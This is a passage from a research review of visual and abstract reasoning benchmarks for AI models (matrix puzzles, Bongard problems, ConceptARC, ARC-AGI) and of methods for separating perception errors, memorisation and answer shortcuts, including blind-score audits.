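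9/16 + (6/16 × 1/2) + (1/16 × 1/4) = 49/64, or 76.6%.

The proportions in the real test may differ, but Llama's 74.2% and GPT-4's 76.6% are about what a solver that can't do arithmetic would get. The reasoning models got most of the arithmetic right but scored only a few points higher, so they must have made more mistakes on the easier rules. The reasoning models answered each puzzle once, whereas the ordinary models' scores pool 21 prompts per puzzle, which reduces the effect of careless errors.

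Camposampiero and colleagues also simulated imperfect perception in text. They added irrelevant attributes with random values and replaced definite values with probabilities over several possible values. In the harshest version, the correct value has a probability of 0.51. The o3-mini scores here are for medium reasoning effort.

| Condition | o3-mini: task | o3-mini: arithmetic | DeepSeek R1: task | DeepSeek R1: arithmetic |
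|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.0% | 60.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% |
| Ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 45.6% | 77.0% | 53.6% |
| Uncertain values | 75.6% | 53.2% | 63.0% | 46.4% |
| Both | 17.0% | 41.1% | 23.2% | 45.3% |

o3-mini's task accuracy fell almost to chance when both difficulties were combined. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the prompts had become too complex, or that the models can't keep track of several uncertain quantities together. The result is harder to interpret because the arithmetic scores hardly fell any further, and a model that still predicts 41% of the arithmetic attributes correctly should comfortably beat chance. The models may have kept finding the rules but made mistakes when matching their predictions to the answer panels, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

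### Bongard problems

Matrix puzzles are easy to translate into text because the same few attributes matter every time. The puzzles that the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in 1970 are harder to translate, since almost any feature can matter. Each shows six pictures that share a concept and six that either lack it or share a contrasting one, and the solver has to say what separates the two sets. The difference might be triangles versus quadrilaterals, or shapes with a horizontal "neck" versus shapes with a vertical one. Nobody could describe the second puzzle as a list of attributes without already knowing that necks mattered.

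In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) tested finding a rule separately from applying it. In one task, a model had to state the rule, and in the other, it received the correct rule and five pictures from each side and had to sort the remaining two. They also built a system in which the model writes small programs to check its proposed rules against the pictures.

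| Solver | Rule given: accuracy | Rule to be found: problems solved, of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.5% | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with programs | 86.5% | 51 |
| People, on average | | 47 |

Guessing would sort about half the pictures correctly, so GPT-4o's 77.5% is equivalent to recognising the concept in 55% of cases and guessing in the rest. It often failed even when it was given the rule, so those failures can't be due to rule finding. Other failures do come from rule finding. In one problem, for example, one set of pictures shows a triangle on the inside of an arc and the other shows a triangle on the outside. The models had handled triangles and concave shapes in earlier problems, but the system never proposed a rule that combined the two.

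Bongard's problems and their solutions have been in print for half a century, so Langenfeld and colleagues checked for memorisation by swapping the two sides. Accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% for GPT-4o and 83.8% for Claude, and they conclude that memorisation doesn't fully explain the results. But they ran the check on the task that gives the model the rule, so there was no solution to recall. A model that had learned the solutions from a list could still reproduce them after the swap, so the check gives little evidence of whether Claude had memorised the answers to the 44 problems it solved.

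Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, had GPT-4o describe each picture on its own before looking for a rule, so that no description could borrow a clue from another picture. On Bongard-LOGO, a set of 12,000 computer-drawn problems, its accuracy rose from 62% to 73%. They also sorted the errors on 100 problems by reading the model's working:

| GPT-4o's errors on 100 problems | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
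|---|---|---|
| Misread a picture | 32 | 13 |
| Found or applied the rule wrongly | 6 | 14 |
| All errors | 38 | 27 |

Across their three datasets, Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to perception. But they assign each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so when the model misreads a picture, any later mistake goes uncounted. Here the descriptions removed 19 misreadings but produced only 11 more right answers, while reasoning errors more than doubled. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how many failures better perception would fix. Wang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to perception, but they also used the prompts to specify which kinds of feature the model should describe. Working that out is part of the puzzle when almost any feature can matter.

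Their clearest evidence comes from a simpler task called ACRE, in which the solver learns which objects make a panel light up. LLaVA-1.5, a weak model, scored 22.0% alone, 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with descriptions written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 93.0% by itself. LLaVA could do most of this reasoning when it was given a better model's descriptions.

The answer format also matters for Bongard problems. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) uses realistic images, made by an image generator, of the abstract concepts in Bongard's drawings. InternVL2.5, the best of the four models tested, chose the right concept 91% of the time from two options and 57% of the time from sixteen. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about 82% and 54%. The wrong options are concepts from other problems, so roughly identifying the right one is often enough to reject a single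 alternative.

*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) addresses shortcuts when the puzzles are built. Some of its rules have two parts, such as "more outlined than filled objects, and the filled ones above". The program includes counterexamples that satisfy only one part of such a rule, so neither part alone separates the two sides. It also rejects any problem in which an irrelevant count, such as the total number of objects, would separate them.

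One study kept 24 combinations of rules out of the fine-tuning data, which restores something like a held-out split for a pretrained model. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a model called UniLIP from 64.1% to 85.0% on familiar rules and from 37.6% to 66.0% on the held-out combinations. The remaining gap of 19 points need not mean a failure to generalise, because the held-out combinations were evidently harder for UniLIP before any fine-tuning, when the gap was 26.5 points. In percentage points, accuracy improved more on the held-out combinations than on the familiar rules.

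### Picture puzzles in 2026

VisuLogic is a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about counting, folding, rotation and combining shapes. With four options, guessing gives about 25%. Jin, Liu and Qian (2026), in *Vis2State*, list the scores of people and models on it and on VisualPuzzles, which has 1,168 questions of several kinds:

| Solver | VisuLogic | VisualPuzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.4% | 75.0% |
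| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | |
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.5% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Vis2State | 49.1% | 75.0% |

Vis2State makes the model write down what is in the picture and what the puzzle asks, then write a program that solves the puzzle from this description alone. If the answer looks wrong, the model can correct the description or the program. On VisuLogic's questions about position, this raised DeepSeek's score from 38.2% to 68.4%, but on spatial questions such as folding, the score rose only two points. A written description probably captures positions much better than how a shape folds. The method also gives the model image tools and more attempts, so not all of the gain comes from separating the description from the solving.

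PuzzleVQA, whose 2,000 questions all come from 20 templates, is nearly solved. GPT-4V scored 45.9% on it. In *VisualCoding*, Liu, Jin and Li (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro now scores 93.6% without tools on a subset of the questions. People average 91%. Liu and colleagues also had Gemini write a reusable program for each type of puzzle and refine it on labelled examples, which raised the score to 98.6%. Because there are so few templates, programs fitted to them can score very well without being able to solve any other kind of puzzle.

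Models released later in 2026 did better than the VisuLogic scores might suggest. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,391 IQ-style puzzles. On the abstract puzzles, 17 older or smaller models averaged 26.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 41.3% and 70.9%. These three scored up to 78.2% on puzzles made from pictures of real objects. All three still scored below people.

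For 209 of the puzzles, each model first had to describe the picture as if to someone who couldn't see it, and another model judged whether the description was correct. When the judge accepted the description, the strongest models still chose the wrong answer about 9% to 12% of the time. These errors look like failures of reasoning, but some may be misread pictures that the judge missed, since it disagreed with human checkers on 6% to 8% of the descriptions by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A rejected description doesn't always mean that the model misread the picture either, because the model may have left out something that it used in its answer.

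*VRIQ* finds few failures of reasoning once the description is right, and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks that people solve intuitively. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, it attributes 53% to errors about what is visible, 41% to errors about what the picture implies and 5% to errors of abstract reasoning.

Results differ on tasks that take many steps. On *Visual Cipher Bench*, published in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 26.7% of 40 long visual puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 21.7%. GPT-6 Astra solved 80.0% of the puzzles about moving and simulating objects, but no model exceeded 13.3% on the puzzles about logic, finding rules or using knowledge. Hints raised the three models' combined accuracy on a selection of the logic puzzles from 3.7% to as much as 29.6%, so part of the difficulty was finding the right idea, but the models usually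 failed even with hints. The puzzles evidently require more than seeing well enough to track moving objects. Their length may contribute as much to the difficulty as their rules, since a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong.

### GenVerOpt and the question of practice

In *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (October 2026), Saeed, Tse and colleagues say their system, GenVerOpt, surpasses people on abstract IQ puzzles without using language. The name stands for generating candidate solutions, verifying them and optimising the result. Most of this process is unnecessary on the puzzles because the candidates are the answer options. A network scores each option separately, as SCL and WReN do, and the system picks the one with the highest score.

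GenVerOpt is a network trained and tested on puzzles from MM-IQ, a public collection on which people average 51%. It trained on 852 puzzles about logical, spatial and geometric relationships, then on 32 about objects that move from cell to cell. The test used 379 other puzzles about movement. GenVerOpt scored higher than people and every other model in the comparison. Many of the other models scored close to the chance level of 25%.

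The comparison with other machines is partly fair. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned the open models on the same data they used to train specialised networks from scratch, but they gave the closed models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, only four worked examples with each prompt.

The comparison with people is harder to defend, since GenVerOpt had 884 practice puzzles with the answers marked. People have watched things move all their lives, but they haven't practiced on hundreds of solved puzzles from the same collection. Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, give an idea of how much such practice can help. Fine-tuning a general model on MM-IQ and PuzzleVQA raised its accuracy on a mixture of four puzzle sets from 24.7% to 48.8%. They take this as proof that models can genuinely learn logical deduction, although they also found that the original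 models often reasoned more stably than the fine-tuned ones.

A fairer test would give people the same practice, or test GenVerOpt on movement puzzles without the 32 examples. GenVerOpt can't choose by majority vote among the options, but it might have learned that certain kinds of panel are more often correct, and a fairer test would also rule out this shortcut. Saeed and colleagues argue that the network doesn't rely on superficial cues because near misses get higher scores than absurd answers. But a network that had learned what correct panels tend to look like could produce the same ranking. A context-blind test would show how often it can find the answer that way.

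### Telling sight, memory and shortcuts apart

A low score may come from misreading the picture, and a high one from remembering the puzzle or using a shortcut. These can also cancel out, as when a model misreads a well-known puzzle and gives the right answer from memory. Three changes to a test would separate them:

| Change | If the model misreads pictures | If it remembers the puzzle | If it uses a shortcut in the answer options |
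|---|---|---|---|
| Add a correct description that doesn't reveal the rule | score rises | little change | little change |
| Draw new puzzles with the same generator | little change | score falls | little change |
| Keep the matrix and the right answer, replace the distractors | little change | little change | score falls |

The description separates misreading from memory and from a shortcut. New puzzles separate memory from a shortcut, because a model can't have memorised them but can still use the shortcut, since the generator reproduces its flaw in every puzzle it makes. New distractors also separate the two, because they remove the shortcut but leave a memorised answer usable. The correct answer must keep its place in the list, since a model may have memorised only its letter.

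Of the three explanations, poor sight has the best evidence, at least for models up to GPT-4o. The evidence on memory is thin, though *VRIQ* offers an indirect hint against it. Some of its abstract puzzles come from published examinations, while Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote new questions about real objects. If models relied mainly on memory, they should do better on the abstract puzzles, yet the best score was higher on the new questions. However, the two sets don't match puzzle for puzzle, and models trained on photographs may just recognise real objects more easily. The researchers also had people check the new questions for answers that could be guessed from the options alone. This should catch obvious flaws but might miss one as subtle as RAVEN's.

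## Checking the rule behind a correct grid in ARC puzzles

In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, the solver draws the answer, so there are no answer options that could give it away. Each task has a few demonstrations, which are pairs of grids in which a rule transforms the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

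There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour a ten-by-ten grid, so guessing is hopeless on most tasks. ARC also has no answer choices, so a solver can't find the answer by majority vote among them, as it can in RAVEN. A drawn grid shows more about a mistake than a wrong choice among eight panels. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC tasks to 260 people. Many of those who failed a task drew exactly the same wrong grid, probably because they had settled on the same mistaken rule.

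Solvers can still take shortcuts when they have to draw the answer grid, because a few demonstrations usually fit more than one rule. Some of those rules rely on coincidences in the examples but may still give the right grid for the new input. To find out which rule a solver used, researchers have to ask the solver to state it.

### 480 grids and the rules behind them

ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023, is a simpler set of ARC-style tasks built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, above and below, counting, and same and different. Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids.

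Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave all 480 puzzles to three reasoning models and asked for both a grid and a rule in words. The models saw the grids either as images or as tables of digits from 0 to 9 standing for the colours. The researchers tested both formats with and without letting the models run Python code. For comparison, they used answers from the 2023 study, in which people worked from pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct grids, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

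| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | | | 73.0 | |

Claude would have scored 72.5% instead of 60.2% if the researchers had accepted grids with formatting errors, such as extra brackets.

The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended but valid rule fits all the demonstrations in some other way. A wrong rule doesn't fit them. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of judges agreed 84.8% of the time, so the classes are usable, but the boundaries between them are not sharp.

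### Sorting shapes by the number of their colour

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes. Claude stated this rule, much as people did. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by putting the lower colour number first, and remove the first two.

A made-up example shows how both rules can fit. Suppose each grid has four shapes of equal size, one above another:

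| Position | Demonstration | New grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | blue (1) | orange (7) |
| Second | yellow (4) | red (2) |
| Third | light blue (8) | green (3) |
| Bottom | red (2) | grey (5) |

In the demonstration, the top and bottom shapes also have the two lowest colour numbers, so both rules remove blue and red. In the new grid, the intended rule removes orange and grey, but Gemini's rule removes red and green. Gemini's grid was also wrong on the real task, but the judges classed its rule as valid because it fitted every demonstration.

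Such a rule can also produce the correct grid. In another task, the correct output is a single cell in the colour found at the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to list the rarest colour numbers in order and return the second smallest, which happened to be the right colour.

Some of the unintended rules don't involve colour numbers. In a task about which shape lies at the bottom of an overlapping stack, Claude's rule picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its own bounding box. In another task, the only plausible answers were a light blue line along the top or one down the right-hand side. The rule o3 gave included the line but not what determined its position, and a rule like that will be right about half the time.

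### How often a correct grid had the wrong rule behind it

The next table shows the percentage of correct grids that came with each kind of rule. For the models, it includes only grids from the text version with Python.

| Rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Unintended but valid | 20.9 | 19.7 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Wrong | 6.3 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
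| Missing or too unclear to judge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini were based on an unintended or wrong rule, as were 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that when models work from text, accuracy can substantially overestimate how well they grasp the intended abstractions.

The comparison with people is less certain than these figures suggest, because the judges couldn't classify nearly a fifth of people's rules. If the unclassified rules were like the rest, about 9% of people's rules would be unintended or wrong. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or wrong, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many of them were probably badly written or left blank by people in a hurry, but the data don't rule it out.

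Looking only at correct grids also leaves out the cases where an unintended rule led a model astray. The percentages that Beger and colleagues give for correct and incorrect grids make it possible to work out how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid:

| Rule stated | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Unintended but valid | 55% | 54% | 36% |

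o3 produced a correct grid with 264 of its 275 intended rules, but with only 76 of its 137 unintended ones. The unintended rules fit every demonstration but fail on nearly half of the new grids, which matches Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, since models may fall back on unintended rules when a task is hard, and hard tasks also tend to have grids that are difficult to draw. But difficulty alone can't easily explain a gap of about 40 percentage points in all three models.

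### Better rules than grids from pictures

With pictures, by contrast, the models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. o3 with Python stated the rule on 40.0% of the items and drew the right grid on 29.2%. The table compares the two measures in the text and picture versions, all with Python. The rule figures for the text version are calculated from the percentages above and the corresponding percentages for incorrect grids.

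| Model and version | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When puzzles were presented as pictures instead of text, o3's score fell by 46 points for grids but only 17 for rules. In about half of the cases where it found the intended rule from a picture, it still drew the wrong grid. Many of these failures came from misreading the image. The judges found errors such as a miscounted row or a misplaced object in 49% of o3's classifiable answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Evidence from matrix and Bongard puzzles also indicates that many failures of vision-language models come from errors in visual perception.

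In the text version, o3's share of correct grids was 21 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Much of o3's lead came from unintended rules that worked and from fewer drawing mistakes. People stated the intended rule on at least 54% of items, no better than o3 or Claude, but their true figure is probably a good deal higher because the 2023 study didn't record rules for incorrect grids.

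### How far to trust a stated rule

People saw pictures, while the models in the text version read digits. Someone given a table of digits might also sort them, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that a high score shows humanlike abstraction, and that others have inferred this from scores on the same tables of digits. That is a fair defence of their main point, but it doesn't show that people given digits would avoid the shortcuts.

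But digits can't be the whole explanation, because when o3 worked from pictures, 30% of its correct grids still rested on an unintended or wrong rule. It often used Python to analyse the images, though, so it may have turned some of them back into numbers first.

In a preliminary test with GPT-5.2, a newer model, the researchers replaced each digit with a symbol such as an exclamation mark or a question mark. On the public evaluation tasks of the original ARC, its accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. They infer that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model too closely to the digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to track. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because a solver that relies on position should draw the same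 picture in the new code, while one that relies on the digits' numerical order often wouldn't.

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the model's grid. In the text version, it did for 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. A match is weak evidence that the model used its stated rule when the grid is correct, because the intended rule and an unintended one could both have produced it. A match is better evidence when the grid is wrong in exactly the way the stated rule predicts.

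The models didn't always give the same kind of rule for an item either. In three runs on 48 items, the judges put a model's rule in the same class all three times for only about 55% of the items, although the overall proportion of each class hardly changed. Across its four text settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of all the items. So when o3 gave an unintended rule, it could often have found the intended one.

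### Ten test grids for each task

ConceptARC has only three test grids per task and has been online since 2023. In *CONCEPTARC AT SCALE*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts, and in November 2026 they released ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 tasks. Each task combines a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an operation such as recolouring or removing. Each has three demonstrations and ten test grids, so a solver whose rule works only by accident is much less likely to get every grid right than it would be with three.

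The researchers reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator then matched 96.75% of the tasks to the intended concept.

The best of the eight pretrained models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5% on single test grids. It did well on finding the centre (83%) and extending shapes to a boundary (81%), but badly on ordering (40%), judging same and different (36%) and counting (33%). It got at least one of the ten test grids right on 93.2% of tasks, but all ten on only 23.2%.

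If Qwen's errors were independent and equally likely on every task, it would get all ten test grids right on only about 1% of tasks (0.635¹⁰). Its success is therefore concentrated in some tasks, as we would expect if it had found a reliable rule for those. But on 70% of tasks it solved some of the test grids and failed on others. Either an unintended rule or drawing errors could produce this pattern. A solver that always had the right rule but had a 10% chance of drawing each grid wrong would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues say that models often fail to apply the inferred rule consistently, which fits both explanations. Asking for the rule each time, as Beger and colleagues did, would help distinguish them.

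A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained only on these tasks provides some evidence that three demonstrations are too few. When the number of demonstrations per task rose from three to 24, the share of test grids it solved rose from 17.6% to 77.4%, and the share of tasks on which it got all ten grids right rose from 2% to 58.3%. More demonstrations rule out more of the rules that fit only by accident, but they also give the network more to train on.

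The researchers also compared the lists of numbers that models compute internally after reading a task's demonstrations. They measured how often the lists for two tasks that shared a feature were closer to each other than to the list for a task without that feature, where chance would give 50%. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B that separated operations best, the figure was 73.4% for tasks that shared an operation, 64.5% for a shared concept and 57.7% for a shared way of selecting objects. The result for operations barely changed when the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike.

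Qwen had therefore extracted something more abstract than how the grids look, though it was organised more by what happens to the objects than by concepts such as inside and outside. This needn't be a shortcut, since the operation is part of the intended rule. It may still be relevant to mistakes like Gemini's, which had the right operation, removing two shapes, but the wrong way of selecting them. Mondorf and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the models use these groupings when they answer.

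### Using a rule in five other ways

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more with it than transform one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five other uses. The model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it, make up a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

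On the 400 public training tasks of the original ARC, five models from early 2026 drew between 63% and 89% of the grids correctly, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. These tests also changed the ranking of the models. Kimi K2.5 drew fewer correct grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63.4% versus 72.9%) but passed all five tests almost twice as often (38.6% versus 20.6%). On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

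Much of the drop comes from having five chances to fail. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five 59% of the time. To account for this, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test and compared two ways of asking five more questions. Asking five different kinds of question exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking one kind five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Varying the questions therefore exposed some extra failures, but most of the failures in this comparison were due to ordinary unreliability.

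Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models contradict their own correct rules. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. But a wrong answer almost has to disagree with a correct program, so this figure is little evidence of contradiction. Each test also took place in a new conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier program and may have inferred a different rule.

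### Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The original ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 keeps its format but has harder tasks, each of which at least two ordinary people have solved, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps some tasks private so that models can't train on them. In its 2026 competition, for systems that run offline on limited hardware, the best entry scored 91.25% on the private tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

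These scores measure whether grids are correct, not which rules produced them, but a score this high limits how many fragile rules can lie behind it. If GPT-6.2 Astra's unintended rules failed about 45% of the time, as o3's did on ConceptARC, then with one attempt per grid it could have used them on at most 9% of the tasks and still scored 95.8%. ARC Prize normally allows two attempts, which would raise the limit to about 21% if the attempts failed independently. Either way, on most of the tasks the model must have used rules that work, though some of these could be unintended rules that always work, which the calculation does not limit.

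Many systems now write their rules as programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. Several agents write and test programs for each task, and another step revises their answers. An unintended rule can still pass a test on the demonstrations, as Gemini's colour-number rule would have. But it is easier to tell which rule produced the grid when the rule is written as a program than when it is described in a sentence.

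ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the demonstrations with games. At each step, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

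The best general model scored 0.51% when ARC-AGI-3 launched and 7.78% in July. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups for an earlier version of the model, which scored 62.7% and 99.9%. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The lower score therefore seems to reflect trouble keeping track of what the model has learned more than an inability to find the rules.

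It is harder to succeed in a game with an accidental rule. In an ordinary ARC task, Gemini couldn't ask for another demonstration that would have exposed its mistake. In a game, a player with a wrong rule soon sees something it didn't predict, and loses actions. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in the adapted setup, which would be very difficult with a poor model of the game. ARC Prize also read the model's notes and found compact records of objects, controls and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan for changing two coloured mechanisms.

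This is good evidence that the model worked out how the games behave, but ARC Prize didn't systematically compare the model's notes with the rules the designers wrote. A rule also only needs to hold in the situations that come up in play. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, calls the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but adds, "What we don't know is how robust that capability is."

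### Is an unintended but valid rule a fault?

Gemini's rule fit all the demonstrations, which are the only evidence a solver has. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as not matching the intended ones, rather than as incorrect. Even people who write programs for ARC tasks can disagree about how far a rule extends. In one task, each row has three cells, and the position of a grey cell decides the colour of the row. One set of programs keeps the three columns, while another extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. Both fit the demonstrations. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested models' programs on the broader versions of the ARC tasks, only about 3% passed. They attributed this to the new grids, which went beyond what anyone could have inferred from the demonstrations.

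Chollet meant ARC to measure reasoning from assumptions about objects, numbers and simple geometry that are close to those people are born with. Solvers are also supposed to prefer simple rules. "Remove the top and bottom shapes" is simpler than sorting by size and then by colour number, so choosing it is part of what the test measures. But which rule is simpler depends on the input, because a system that reads digits can sort numbers more easily than it can find shapes.

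It is more useful to ask whether the rule still works on the kinds of new grids the demonstrations suggest. The colour-number rule fails as soon as the colours change. Claude's rule for overlapping shapes fails when the bottom shape fills most of its box. Other unintended rules are much sounder. For a task about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. The judges classed this rule as unintended because it doesn't mention shapes or containment, but it is close to how a mathematician might define "outside". It would go wrong mainly on solid objects at least three cells thick, whose inner cells touch no empty area. The 27% figure is hard to interpret because it counts this rule and the colour-number rule as the same kind of failure.

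Researchers could replace much of this judgement with a direct test by turning each stated rule into a program and running it on new grids from the same generator. The program-writing test in *PotARCin* is close to this, running each program on roughly 300 generated examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all five tests on 58% of the public ARC tasks, so it wrote a working program for at least that share, whether or not it used the designers' concepts. The main doubt is whether it relied on memory, because it had probably seen those tasks in training.

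## Auditing a benchmark by hiding the picture

Deciding whether a model's stated rule is the intended one takes a lot of human judgement. It is much easier to hide the picture and count how many questions a model can still answer. RAVEN failed the version of this test for matrix puzzles, and CLEVR's questions were put through a similar test from the start. Researchers now use it on general benchmarks for vision-language models, which ask about photographs, diagrams, medical scans and videos. A model's accuracy without the picture is called its blind score.

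Models often score high on visual benchmarks even without the images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 18 benchmarks and gave the remaining text to five recent models, eight times per question. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. That ratio is not adjusted for guessing. On a test with four options, a model that scores 50% with the pictures and guesses at random without them would score about 25%, keeping half its accuracy.

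Models score poorly on some benchmarks when the images are hidden. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1% to 9% without images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which covers ten subject areas, adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 points in one area and 77.3 points in another.

How researchers hide the picture can also affect the score. *HumanVQA* (2026) gave most models the text alone but sent a plain grey image to those that can't run without one. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 60% without the real pictures and from 57% to 94% with them. Asadi and colleagues found that if nobody mentions that the image is missing, models usually describe one and answer from the description. When the researchers told models that there was no image and asked them to guess, accuracy fell markedly. A blind score is therefore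 a lower bound on how well a model can do from the text alone, and refusals to answer may make a benchmark seem to depend on its pictures more than it does. The invented descriptions also read like real ones, so a model's explanation is weak evidence that it used the picture.

### What a model knows and what the test teaches it

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways a model can answer without visual input. It can use knowledge from pretraining, such as how tall refrigerators usually are, or it can use patterns in the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, the answer to over half the counting questions is "2". Some questions in CV-Bench, a similar benchmark of still images, ask which of two objects is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions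 that mention them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one.

An ordinary blind test finds the first kind of shortcut but can easily miss the second, because a model that has never trained on VSI-Bench has no reason to favour "2". Brown and colleagues therefore train a model to find the patterns. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
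2. Train a text-only language model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth.
4. Repeat this until each fold has been left out once, starting from the untrained model each time, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the score that the same model gets on the same questions without any training.

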